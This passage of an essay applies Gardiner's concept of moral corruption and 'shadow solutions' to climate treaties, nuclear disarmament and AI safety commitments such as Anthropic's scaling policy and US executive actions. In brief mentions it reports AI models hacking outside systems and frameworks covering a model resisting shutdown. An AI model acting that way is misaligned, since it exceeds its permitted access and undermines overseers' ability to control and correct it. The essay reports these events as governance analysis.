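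Unlike false witness, complacency and selective attention can rely entirely on true statements, so fact-checking will not expose them. Gardiner adds that the complexity of climate change suits each generation perfectly, because it lets that generation exploit its position without admitting this even to itself.

### Choosing not to know

Experiments support the idea that people use uncertainty as an excuse. In the basic version of a game from Dana, Weber and Kuang's *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), a player chooses between two ways of dividing money with a stranger.

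| Choice | Player gets | Stranger gets |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | $6 | $1 |
| Fair | $5 | $5 |

The selfish choice gives the player $1 more and the stranger $4 less. Most players choose the fair division, which seems to show they care about fairness.

In another version, players still see their own payoffs, $6 or $5, but the stranger's are hidden. The $6 option is equally likely to be bad for the stranger, as in the table, or better for both. Players can find out which by clicking a button, at no cost. Someone who cared about the stranger would click, yet many players preferred not to know, and generosity fell significantly. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result with a double-blind design, which makes it less likely that players were only trying to impress the experimenters.

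Sharing a decision has a similar effect. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes a version in which two players decide together, and the stranger gets the bad division only if both choose it. Each player was then much more likely to choose selfishly, presumably because neither would bear the blame alone. Developers who jointly create a danger can make the same excuse.

In *Ignorance by choice*, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) combined the results of many experiments in which people could easily learn how their choices would affect others. The experiments covered 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. Forty per cent of participants avoided this information, and altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points less common as a result.

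A rough calculation suggests that about two-fifths of the people who did not look (15.6 ÷ 40) were making excuses and would have been generous if they had known the facts. The other three-fifths would have acted the same way if informed, some selfishly and some generously. This assumes that the people who looked behaved as they would have if the researchers had told them, so that the whole drop came from the 40 per cent who did not look.

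These players were dividing small sums with strangers, and they could settle the question at once by pressing a button. No test can settle so easily whether an AI system will escape human control, so avoiding information about that risk should be easier to excuse. A company that declines to run a dangerous-capability test can always say that the test would have been inconclusive.

The experiments also leave out the effect of other people's opinions. In *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, the political theorist Kai Spiekermann argues that people can maintain biased beliefs much more easily when all their peers share them. An engineer who thinks the risk is negligible will rarely have to defend that view if all their colleagues agree.

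### Moral complacency about AI

People can also avoid a moral question by leaving it to a machine. In *The perfect technological storm* (2024), the philosopher Marten Kaas adapts Gardiner's model to this temptation. He borrows Brian Cantwell Smith's distinction between reckoning, which is calculation, and judgement, which involves ethical commitment and responsibility. Kaas argues that AI systems reckon extremely well but lack the commitments that judgement requires. People may still let these systems replace human judgement and stop taking responsibility for the results, a state he calls moral complacency.

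In his version of the storm, opacity, overtrust and the difficulty of assigning responsibility converge. Suppose a military officer gets a warning from an AI system that enemy missiles are on their way. The officer can't see how the system reached its conclusion, but it has been right a thousand times before. If the officer recommends retaliation and the warning is false, the officer can blame the system, its makers can blame the officer, and the commanders can say that they followed the procedure. Each problem makes the others worse, because people who can't inspect a system have to rely on its record, and relying on its record makes them stop feeling responsible for its errors.

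In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles had been launched. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more than five. Kaas worries that people will gradually lose the habit of making that kind of judgement. This worry applies even if AI systems are reliable, because the better they become, the more reasonable it seems to trust them and the less practice people get in doubting them.

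Kaas keeps Gardiner's idea of converging obstacles but drops most of what made climate change an intergenerational problem. The complacent people he describes may gain only convenience, and their victims may be their contemporaries. Moral complacency is therefore related to moral corruption but distinct from it. The two can reinforce each other, since a company that wants to cut staff has a motive to believe that its systems need little supervision.

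### Creative myopia

Some self-serving arguments appeal to excellent moral reasons. Gardiner noticed this while studying geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the environment on a global scale. In 2006 the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen revived interest in injecting sulphate particles into the stratosphere to block some sunlight. Crutzen thought cutting emissions was by far the better policy but had little hope that governments would do it.

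Gardiner describes what he calls the "Arm the Future" argument for researching geoengineering. According to this argument, if governments keep failing to cut emissions, people forty or more years from now may have to choose between geoengineering and a climate catastrophe. Geoengineering would then be the lesser evil, but they could choose it only if scientists had already done the research, so the research should start now.

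The argument rests on a strong reason, protecting future people from catastrophe, but that reason supports cutting emissions even more. A government that makes this argument after ruling out deep cuts merely because they are expensive or unpopular is guilty of creative myopia, which means justifying an act by strong moral reasons that would better support alternatives one has ruled out for lesser motives. Gardiner adds that the reasons themselves condemn those motives, since someone who really puts the safety of future people first cannot put convenience ahead of it.

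The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Suppose a company says it must release a powerful system now because the system will save a million lives a year through better medicine. Suppose also that another six months of testing would reduce the risk of extinction from 2 to 1 per cent. About half a million people would die because of the delay, but in a world of eight billion people it would save 80 million lives on average. If the company refuses to wait because it might lose customers, saving lives is not its real reason. If more testing would not reduce the risk, the company's argument still holds, because the aim of saving lives would not favour waiting.

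Gardiner found another gap in the geoengineering argument, which he calls the paradox of political inertia. Supporters say geoengineering may be necessary because governments are too inert to cut emissions. Yet they imagine the same governments compensating countries whose rainfall geoengineering disrupts and setting up fair international control. These tasks are hard in much the same way as cutting emissions, so inertia would probably prevent them too. An AI developer makes a similar mistake if it says ruthless competition forces it to build dangerous systems but expects the winner to share the benefits fairly.

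### Preston's objection

Preston (2013), in *Moral Turbulence and Geoengineering*, agreed that moral corruption was possible but did not think it had yet appeared in the geoengineering debate. Leading scientific bodies had called for emission cuts as well as research, and he thought people should take the scientists at their word. He also warned that the charge is politically harmful, because well-meaning researchers become defensive when someone suggests they just want to avoid dealing with emissions. Preston concluded that people should heed the warning about moral corruption but not let it drive the discussion.

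Gardiner replied that his subject was public discourse, not the researchers' motives. His second, much smaller concern is the people who accept an argument and act on it, usually governments and the citizens behind them. This is why he is more interested in John Dashwood than in Fanny. A scientist may offer the "Arm the Future" argument in good faith, but that doesn't improve a government's reasoning if the government accepts the argument as an excuse to do nothing about emissions.

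Gardiner was less willing than Preston to rely on public statements. Daniel Sarewitz, who served on an American expert panel on geoengineering, wrote that he and others had conceded some points to gain influence over others they cared about more. Gardiner had withdrawn from the same panel's report, mainly because it proposed leaving international cooperation to a group of willing and well-resourced countries. A leading researcher also advised him not to assume that scientists believe the arguments they publish.

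As for political harm, Gardiner said he had seen no evidence that ethicists were losing the chance to work with scientists. In his experience, many scientists already feared that others would use their research to make matters worse, and the idea of moral corruption helped them express that fear. Carr and Preston (2017), in *Skewed vulnerabilities and moral corruption in global perspectives on climate engineering*, later found that some concerns of vulnerable populations resembled those of the ethicists.

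Gardiner's reply deals with the accusation against researchers better than with the effect of making it. Most people who hear the word "corruption" will think of bribery or bad faith, even if a philosopher means something else. Linh Vu, who led the study that pooled the wilful-ignorance experiments, has suggested that moralistic framing threatens people's self-image and encourages them to avoid information. She recommends making the ethical option the default instead, though she says researchers still need to test the idea more systematically. If she is right, a campaign that accuses AI engineers of moral corruption could make them less willing to look at evidence of danger.

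### Telling corruption from honest disagreement

Calling an argument corrupt does not refute it. An AI executive who says that delay will lead to deaths may profit from moving fast, but that does not affect whether the claim is true. People can also use the charge to discredit any opponent, because they can treat a denial of corruption as a symptom of it.

People who warn of extinction are also susceptible to self-serving reasoning. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and they went on building more powerful systems. A critic could call this hypocrisy, or suspect them of advertising how powerful their products were. In his essay, Andreessen accused some executives of wanting regulation to protect them from new competitors, and noted that some people are paid to worry about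 AI. Safety researchers do depend on others taking the danger seriously, but Andreessen's firm also depends on others investing in AI.

A speaker's interests do affect how strongly their support for an argument counts as evidence that it is sound. Suppose an argument has a 50 per cent chance of being sound before anyone knows who supports it. The table gives invented figures for three kinds of speaker.

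| Speaker | Would make the argument if sound | Would make it if unsound | Chance it is sound, once made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits from the conclusion | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Has no stake | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| Loses by the conclusion | 50% | 5% | 91% |

Hearing the argument from a speaker with no stake raises the chance that its conclusion is true from 50 per cent to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82 per cent. A speaker who profits would make the argument whether or not its conclusion is true, so hearing it from them leaves the chance at 50 per cent. Self-interest is therefore a reason to ignore a speaker's endorsement and examine the argument, but it is not evidence that the conclusion is false.

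Gardiner says that people who are vulnerable to moral corruption should be especially cautious about arguments that appear to reduce their responsibilities. Such arguments may be sound, but people should examine them carefully.

Uneven standards of proof are a useful sign of self-serving reasoning. In CRITIQUE's *Interview with Professor Stephen M. Gardiner on climate change and philosophy* (2021), Gardiner notes that philosophers often question whether nonhuman nature has value, though they also disagree deeply about the value of human beings. He doesn't object to the doubts, but asks why people treat them as relevant mainly when taking them seriously would make life easier.

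Gardiner sees the same pattern in arguments about responsibility. The philosopher Dale Jamieson holds that ordinary ideas of responsibility fail to apply to climate change because no identifiable person harms another. Gardiner answers that similar puzzles arise whenever citizens leave a task to institutions that then fail. If every police officer in upstate New York resigned and the state and federal governments did nothing, other citizens would still have some responsibility to get order restored. He worries that affluent people who find the puzzle especially serious in the climate case may be complicit in moral corruption.

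A conclusion that stays the same whatever the evidence is also suspicious. Suppose a company opposes regulation first because its AI systems are too weak to be dangerous, and later because they have become too important to national security. Each argument might be sound, but the company should be able to name some finding that would make it accept regulation. Likewise, a critic who takes an AI system's bad behaviour as proof of danger and its good behaviour as proof of deception should be able to describe a result that would be reassuring.

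Another test is whether people accept their own argument when a rival uses it. Many defenders of nuclear deterrence fail, because they say that nuclear weapons keep the peace but consider them intolerable in the hands of an enemy. Waltz, who argued for decades that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons might make the world safer, passed when he wrote in 2012 that a nuclear-armed Iran would probably make the Middle East more stable. This is good evidence that he was not just defending his own country's advantage, though it does not show that he was right.

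None of these signs is conclusive. An honest person can apply uneven standards out of carelessness, and a skilful advocate can learn to avoid showing any of the signs. They are more reliable for judging a whole debate than an individual. If most of the errors in a hundred published arguments favour the people who paid for them, the debate is distorted even if nobody can identify a dishonest author.

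Di Paola doubts that clearer thinking is enough. He argues that if moral corruption works by changing people's judgement, they cannot rely on that judgement to lead them to resist it. He also thinks that, by Gardiner's own account, the problem is rooted in short-sighted motives, which better arguments may not change. He recommends that individuals firmly resolve to act, for whatever reason appeals to them, and keep that resolution even if they meet contrary information or others do nothing.

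Gardiner finds this too dogmatic, because virtue should respond to reasons and new evidence. A government that resolved never to reconsider its AI policy would struggle to correct it if it turned out to be dangerous. He prefers Aristotle's advice that people who have not yet acquired a virtue should lean towards the extreme that tempts them less. A company that profits from speed would lean towards delay when the evidence was unclear, but would change course if the evidence against delay became strong.

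## Measures that look like action: the climate record

Self-serving reasoning can shape policies as well as arguments. A government that wants to avoid a costly duty can adopt a weak measure and claim to have done its duty, rather than openly refuse. Gardiner calls such measures shadow solutions. He defines them as proposals that miss the real problem, which in the climate case is an ethical one, and serve the much narrower concerns of whoever can influence policy.

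### Why a weak measure is better than open refusal

A weak agreement spares present voters and businesses large costs and gives leaders a reason to wait for results before doing anything harder. It also calms critics, who would have a clear target if leaders openly refused to act, and reassures people who want action. Steurer (2021), in *The climate dissonance theory*, calls this "tokenism" and describes it as a defence mechanism of people who accept that the problem is real. In his view, symbolic policies hardly cut pollution but let people believe they are doing everything they can.

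A shadow solution can still do some good. Gardiner points out that governments negotiating over the climate may be trying to protect all their citizens indefinitely, only those now alive, or only the political and economic elite over the next few elections or business cycles. Each aim calls for a different agreement, and an agreement that achieves one may fail to achieve another.

Suppose the first percentage point of emission cuts costs 1, the second costs 2, and so on. Each point is worth 60 in total, of which 10 goes to people now alive. Governments that cooperate perfectly and count everyone will cut emissions by 60 per cent, because each point up to the 60th is worth at least what it costs. If they cooperate just as well but count only the living, they will stop at 10 per cent. Their treaty then gives people now alive benefits worth 100 at a cost of 55, and every country may keep its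 promises. If the governments present this treaty as protecting future generations, it is a shadow solution, because it leaves out five-sixths of the cuts those generations need.

Such a policy can also grow stronger without any change of motive. If the damage comes closer and each point becomes worth 20 to the living, they will cut emissions by 20 per cent. In 2011 Gardiner predicted such a change using a simple model of successive powerful generations. The model implied very weak action from 1990 to 2009 and modest improvement from 2010 to 2029. After that, governments would cut emissions somewhat more but put most of their effort into adaptation, military spending and geoengineering research.

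### Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris

In 1992 developed countries volunteered to hold their emissions at 1990 levels by 2000, but failed. Governments then tried binding targets in the Kyoto Protocol, returned to voluntary pledges at Copenhagen, and built the Paris Agreement around such pledges.

| Agreement | Reaction at the time | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Kyoto (1997, rescued in 2001) | The EU's environment commissioner said negotiators could look their children in the eye and be proud | In 2008 the head of the UN climate secretariat said it had not worked in terms of emission cuts |
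| Copenhagen (2009) | Widespread condemnation, though some praised its inclusiveness | Rich countries reached their 2020 target of $100 billion a year in climate finance two years late |
| Paris (2015) | The UN Secretary-General called it "a monumental success for the planet and its people" | Global emissions reached a record high in 2024 |

The Kyoto Protocol set developed countries an average target of cutting emissions by 5 per cent from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. The countries with targets produced only about 30 per cent of global emissions, so full compliance would have cut the world total by roughly 1.5 per cent (0.05 × 0.30). Germany and Britain had already begun some of these cuts in the early 1990s for other reasons. The United States withdrew in 2001, and Canada later left without meeting its target.

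The Paris Agreement includes nearly every country and aims to keep warming well below 2°C while pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Each government writes its own pledge, and no common formula links the pledges to the temperature goal. Countries also measure their cuts from different starting years. Near the end of the talks, the United States objected to a sentence saying that developed countries "shall" take the lead in cutting emissions. The organisers changed the word to "should" and called the original a typographical error.

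Every five years, governments review their collective progress, but the review does not judge individual countries. A separate committee promotes compliance, but it must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Gardiner thinks this undermines the hope that countries would shame one another into doing more.

Bourban (2026), in *Climate Policy after Paris*, reports that global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by 72 per cent since 1990. He had based his earlier reform proposals on the Paris Agreement's five-year cycle of new pledges, but after the first round he concluded that reforming the agreement was no longer enough.

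Supporters of the Paris Agreement say that it was only a first step and that a stricter agreement was not available. Gardiner replies that people said the same about Kyoto, and that after thirty years governments cannot keep defending everything as a first step. This is a good answer to the claim that stronger action will follow automatically, but it does not show that governments would have signed a stronger treaty in 2015. Kyoto had binding targets, and the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew.

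### What UNEP says in defence of Paris

Each year, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) compares countries' emissions with their climate goals. The *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, and 2.3–2.5°C if countries carried out their pledges in full. As Gardiner notes, the world has a 66 per cent chance of staying below UNEP's main estimates. UNEP also gave a more cautious estimate, in which current policies leave a 10 per cent chance of exceeding 3.3°C. The upper error bar on that estimate reached 4.6°C.

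UNEP nevertheless denied that these figures showed a failure of the Paris Agreement, and gave four reasons:

- Projected emissions have fallen since 2015.
- Many countries have promised to reach net zero, the point at which they remove as much greenhouse gas as they emit.
- Governance and accountability have improved.
- Countries are adopting renewable energy faster.

Projected warming has fallen substantially. According to the UN's 2023 review, the projection for 2100 was 3.7–4.8°C when governments met in 2010 and 3.0–3.2°C by the time of the Paris Agreement. Warming of 2.8°C rather than 3.2°C would spare many people serious harm. UNEP's 2026 summary, which appears in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), reports that solar and wind power have outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts since Paris, and that there is evidence that climate policies reduce emissions.

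### Gardiner's replies on baselines

Gardiner argues that people should judge the climate process by its own objective of preventing dangerous warming. He compares UNEP to a coach who promises a championship, loses most of the season's games, and then claims credit for beating a couple of weak teams. He is right that a treaty can reduce warming and still fail at what its signatories promised. But whether Paris met its goal is a separate question from whether it made warming lower than it would otherwise have been.

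Gardiner's strongest reply concerns the choice of probability. A policy with a 66 per cent chance of staying below a limit has a one in three chance of exceeding it, and few people would board an aircraft at those odds. How much protection future people should have is a moral question, and he complains that neither the modellers nor the governments had to answer it openly. He welcomed UNEP's decision to add the 90 per cent estimates to a main graph in 2025.

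He also objects that UNEP's graphs show current policies as the worst case, although governments can reverse them. The United States has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement twice. Between UNEP's 2024 and 2025 reports, projected warming under countries' pledges fell by 0.3°C, but UNEP said that 0.1°C of this came from changes in method and that the latest American withdrawal would cancel another 0.1°C. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) gives the 2026 projection as 2.6°C, which is above the previous year's range.

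In the 2026 summary, UNEP acknowledged that the world had lost the chance to limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. It therefore adopted a new scenario in which temperatures peak at 1.7–1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100. Countries' pledges for 2035 fall short of this scenario by the equivalent of 16 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, compared with 25 billion under the old one. A reader who saw only these two figures might think that countries had closed more than a third of the gap, when in fact UNEP had changed the target. UNEP explained the change openly, and it makes sense to plan for what is still possible. But if every missed target is replaced with an easier one, the process can always seem close to succeeding.

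### Gardiner's replies on attribution

Any improvement in the outlook may not be due to the Paris Agreement. Countries often pledge what they already planned to do, and cheaper solar panels would have reduced emissions without a treaty. Gardiner also cites UNEP, which called 2009–2019 a "lost decade" and found that emissions in 2019 were roughly what it would have expected if governments had adopted no new climate policies after 2005.

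Gardiner is right to demand evidence that Paris caused the improvement, but the lost decade is weak evidence about Paris's effect, because governments reached the agreement in late 2015, more than halfway through the decade, and many of their first pledges were for 2030. A fair test would compare emissions with what they would have been without the agreement, which no one can observe. This uncertainty counts against both UNEP's claim that Paris's role as a pivotal force is "indisputable" and confident claims that Paris achieved nothing.

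Gardiner's replies to UNEP's other reasons vary in strength. He distrusts net-zero pledges because they are voluntary and mostly due decades from now, and because countries have broken similar promises before. He says that growth in total energy use has exceeded the gains from renewables, and that fossil fuels still supply over 80 per cent of the world's energy. That is true so far, but a new technology can grow quickly for years before it displaces an old one.

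### Whether partial success could count against him

Falling projections fit Gardiner's analysis because he expects limited action. They also fit the view that governments care about the future but find the problem hard, so the total amount of progress does not show which explanation is right.

In the numerical example, a generation that cares only about itself will never pay for the eleventh percentage point, because it costs the living 11 and brings them only 10. If governments regularly accepted such losses for the sake of people born much later, that kind of progress would count against Gardiner's argument even if warming still exceeded 2°C. Cheap solar power is poor evidence either way, because people who cared nothing about the future would also buy it.

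The subsidies that made solar power cheap are a harder case for Gardiner. In the 2000s, German households paid a surcharge on their electricity bills to support solar panels that could not yet compete on price. The motives were mixed, since politicians also hoped to create jobs and a new industry. Still, critics could use examples like this against Gardiner, and to answer them he would need to show that the living expected to gain more than they paid.

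### Arming the future

The geoengineering research proposed in the "Arm the Future" argument for the sake of later generations could be a shadow solution too. It costs little and requires nothing of today's emitters, yet a government that funds it can say it is preparing to save the planet.

Gardiner accepts that geoengineering could be justified in some circumstances, and that those circumstances might arise. His objection, the paradox of political inertia, is that governments without the will to cut emissions would probably also lack the will to manage geoengineering fairly.

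Preston thinks that blocking sunlight temporarily could be responsible only with a plan for stopping, including significant emission cuts. A world that turned to geoengineering because it could not cut emissions would therefore have to cut them anyway in order to stop.

Suppose governments have a 20 per cent chance of finding the will to make deep emissions cuts and, if they don't, a 20 per cent chance of finding the will to manage geoengineering fairly. The backup plan then succeeds in 16 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.2), and both plans fail in 64 per cent. If whatever prevented the cuts also lowers the chance of fair management to 5 per cent, the backup succeeds in 4 per cent of cases.

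Countries might use geoengineering despite the paradox. A few could probably inject particles into the stratosphere on their own, and a sudden disaster might frighten them into it. They could do so with no plan for stopping and without compensating the people they harmed. Gardiner worries about this outcome and criticises the debate for assuming that only ethical versions of geoengineering are available.

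### Five tests for a shadow solution

Gardiner's criticisms of Kyoto and Paris suggest five questions to ask about any measure that claims to protect the future.

| Test | The Paris Agreement |
|---|---|
| Does it bind the people who adopt it? | Governments set their own pledges and pay no penalty for missing them |
| Do its supporters measure it against its stated goal? | They often compare it with earlier projections |
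| Whom does it protect? | Both present and future people, but far less than the temperature goals require |
| When do the hard steps fall due? | Many net-zero targets fall around 2050, long after most of the leaders who set them will have left office |
| Does it displace stronger measures? | Gardiner thinks so, but this is hard to prove |

No single feature of an agreement shows that governments are acting for future generations. Kyoto had binding targets, but countries could leave. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer binds its members and restricts trade with non-members. But it also protects living people from skin cancer, so its success does not show that governments will make sacrifices for later generations. An agreement can also be fair to everyone alive and still fail future people. Gardiner warns of "unholy alliances against the future", in which rich groups win the support of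 poor ones by offering them a share of the short-term gains from fossil fuels.

Whether a weak measure does harm depends mostly on what it displaces. Even a small cut in emissions is a gain if the government would otherwise have done nothing. But if voters conclude from the small cut that the problem is under control, and stop pressing for a law that would have cut emissions five times as much, the small cut leaves future people worse off.

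## Measures that look like action on nuclear and AI risk

The five tests for a shadow solution also apply to promises about nuclear weapons and AI, starting with whether a promise binds the people who make it.

### The pledge to disarm

Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. The duty is legally binding, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must conclude such negotiations as well as hold them. But the article sets no date for disarmament and no limit on warheads.

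Nobody inspects compliance with Article VI either. International inspectors do check that countries without nuclear weapons are not building them, which is the half of the bargain that the five recognised nuclear powers wanted. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested bombs, sued Britain at the International Court of Justice for breaking the disarmament pledge. The judges split eight to eight, and the court's president used a casting vote to dismiss the case, ruling that the two countries had no legal dispute.

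The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000. Most of the fall followed the end of the Cold War and separate treaties between Washington and Moscow, so it is hard to say how much Article VI contributed. The last of those treaties, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed up to eighteen on-site inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though it said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor ready.

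New START achieved its intended limits for most of the time it was in force, so as an arms control treaty it was not a shadow solution. But the two governments also presented it as part of fulfilling Article VI, and it left each of them able to destroy the other. Its limit was nearly eight times the 200 or so warheads that Rendall thought each side should keep.

The nuclear powers have also used the Non-Proliferation Treaty to resist a stronger measure. In 2017, 122 countries adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The five powers did not take part, and in 2018 they declared that the ban contradicted the older treaty and risked undermining it. However, the ban binds no country that has nuclear weapons, so it too could be a shadow solution if its supporters treat adopting it as a substitute for disarmament.

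The Non-Proliferation Treaty has done better at limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do today.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the following February. Each would say what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would stay below that level. If it could not, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

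This is a stronger promise than any in the Paris Agreement, but each company chooses its own threshold and judges whether it has reached that threshold. Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, count twelve companies with such frameworks in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, so at least four of the original sixteen had none almost two years after the summit.

Publishing a framework is also much easier than managing a risk well. In 2025 Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where accidents can kill many people. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. These scores are for the documents, so a company's behaviour could be better or worse than its score.

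Companies have since both loosened and tightened their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a separate category of severe risk, and said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones. That September, Google DeepMind expanded its framework to cover harmful manipulation and the possibility of a model resisting shutdown.

### What Anthropic removed and added

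Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023 and rewrote it in February 2026. The table compares the versions, using Williams and Freund's account and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as it stood in July.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if safeguards fall short | A pause, with an exception if rivals lacked equivalent safeguards | A promised delay in two situations, both of which depend on rivals |
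| Security against theft by hostile states | Required at a later danger level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Current safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Required |
| Public assessment of overall risk | Mostly model by model | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Future safety goals | Largely undefined | Published, but not binding |

Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it clearly leads every competitor, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. It does not promise to delay in a close race against a careless rival. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision to the company.

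In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change besides competition. It said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger level, that governments had acted slowly, and that a company could not meet the strictest security standards alone. Williams and Freund report another reason: if crossing a threshold triggers a costly pause, a company has a motive to deny crossing it.

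A promise that a company will not keep works better as a shadow solution than an openly weak promise, because it reassures more people. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, and they prefer honesty about this. They also note that in 2023 the old exception covered only an "extreme emergency", and that Anthropic later widened it to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

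But the old promise had some value even if Anthropic was unlikely to keep it. Anthropic would have faced public scrutiny for breaking it, and governments would have received a credible warning if the company had kept it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

Anthropic still does most of the checking itself. At least 200 employees see each complete Risk Report, and a trust that oversees the company's mission can request an outside review. Another outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

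The record of compliance is mixed. Anthropic (2026) lists several small failures in its first year under the policy, including a round of tests that finished three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse. It has also met non-binding goals, including an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, which it finished almost three months early according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

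### When the hard step fell due

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company considers it crossed if AI capabilities improve at twice the normal rate, or it expects them to, and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. Anthropic changed the definition in February, April and July 2026, which could look like an attempt to avoid crossing the threshold. But in November it told investors it had crossed it, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. It based this on the models it expected to build, and said its newest released model probably had not crossed the threshold.

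Later that month, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions and values. No security incident had forced the decision. The company also promised that, after training each model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable.

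Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier. She also notes that chief executive Dario Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The company's own trial is less than a quarter as long as the shortest period he proposes.

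The delay went beyond what the policy clearly required, so it counts against the view that voluntary measures never change conduct. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic is willing to accept a large loss for future people's sake. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, so investors may not have seen the delay as a sacrifice. A delay that let a rival take Anthropic's customers would be a harder test of that willingness.

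### Washington's framework and accord

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order calling for a "voluntary framework" to give the US government access to the most capable models up to thirty days before release. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the aim as quickly deploying the best and safest technology to defeat threats. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, so in principle a company could refuse to take part.

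The government did stop releases. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

Unlike a shadow solution, which looks stronger than it is, this framework looked weaker than the government's actual conduct. The pressure on companies came from export controls, which also gave them a reason to cooperate with later requests. But outsiders cannot tell whether the models were any safer after nineteen days. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The stated aims also concern national security and American industry, so officials could meet them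 without reducing the risk that a developer loses control of its own system.

In September Trump announced a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document. They agreed to four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

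Whether the accord does harm depends on what its supporters do next. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, announced that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. If Congress takes Sacks's view, the accord could take the place of a law with penalties. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the commitments legally binding. That change would count against calling the accord a shadow solution.

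### "Joint guardrails" with China

After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed that AI needed some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. China said in its account of the meeting that AI should always remain under human control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government included that agreement in a written statement after the talks.

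Nobody can check compliance with a promise that has no written text. Even the phrase "human control" could mean that an officer approves every strike or that a general approves the system once. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi had at least stated in writing that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, although they did not provide for verification either.

The two governments took a more practical step in September, when they agreed on regular talks about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes this channel. It could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, though it would not stop either country from building a dangerous system. Agreeing to it also requires almost no sacrifice, so the agreement does not show that either government would give up an advantage.

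### How the ozone treaties grew stronger

Weak agreements sometimes become strong ones. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised little more than to study the ozone layer and share information. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to halve the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer, by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs, and in 1992 developed countries moved their deadline forward to 1996.

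The treaty made this easier by having scientific panels regularly review the evidence and letting members then vote to tighten the limits on chemicals it already controls. These votes bind every member, including those who voted against. It also helped that industry was developing substitutes and that living people stood to gain.

Some AI promises have begun to follow the same path. California, New York and the European Union now require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, as Anthropic and a few others first did voluntarily. But the companies still write much of the frameworks' content, and Anthropic's directors can weaken its policy as well as strengthen it. None of the AI pledges has a procedure for tightening limits over a company's or government's objection.

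### Leaving the problem to later AI

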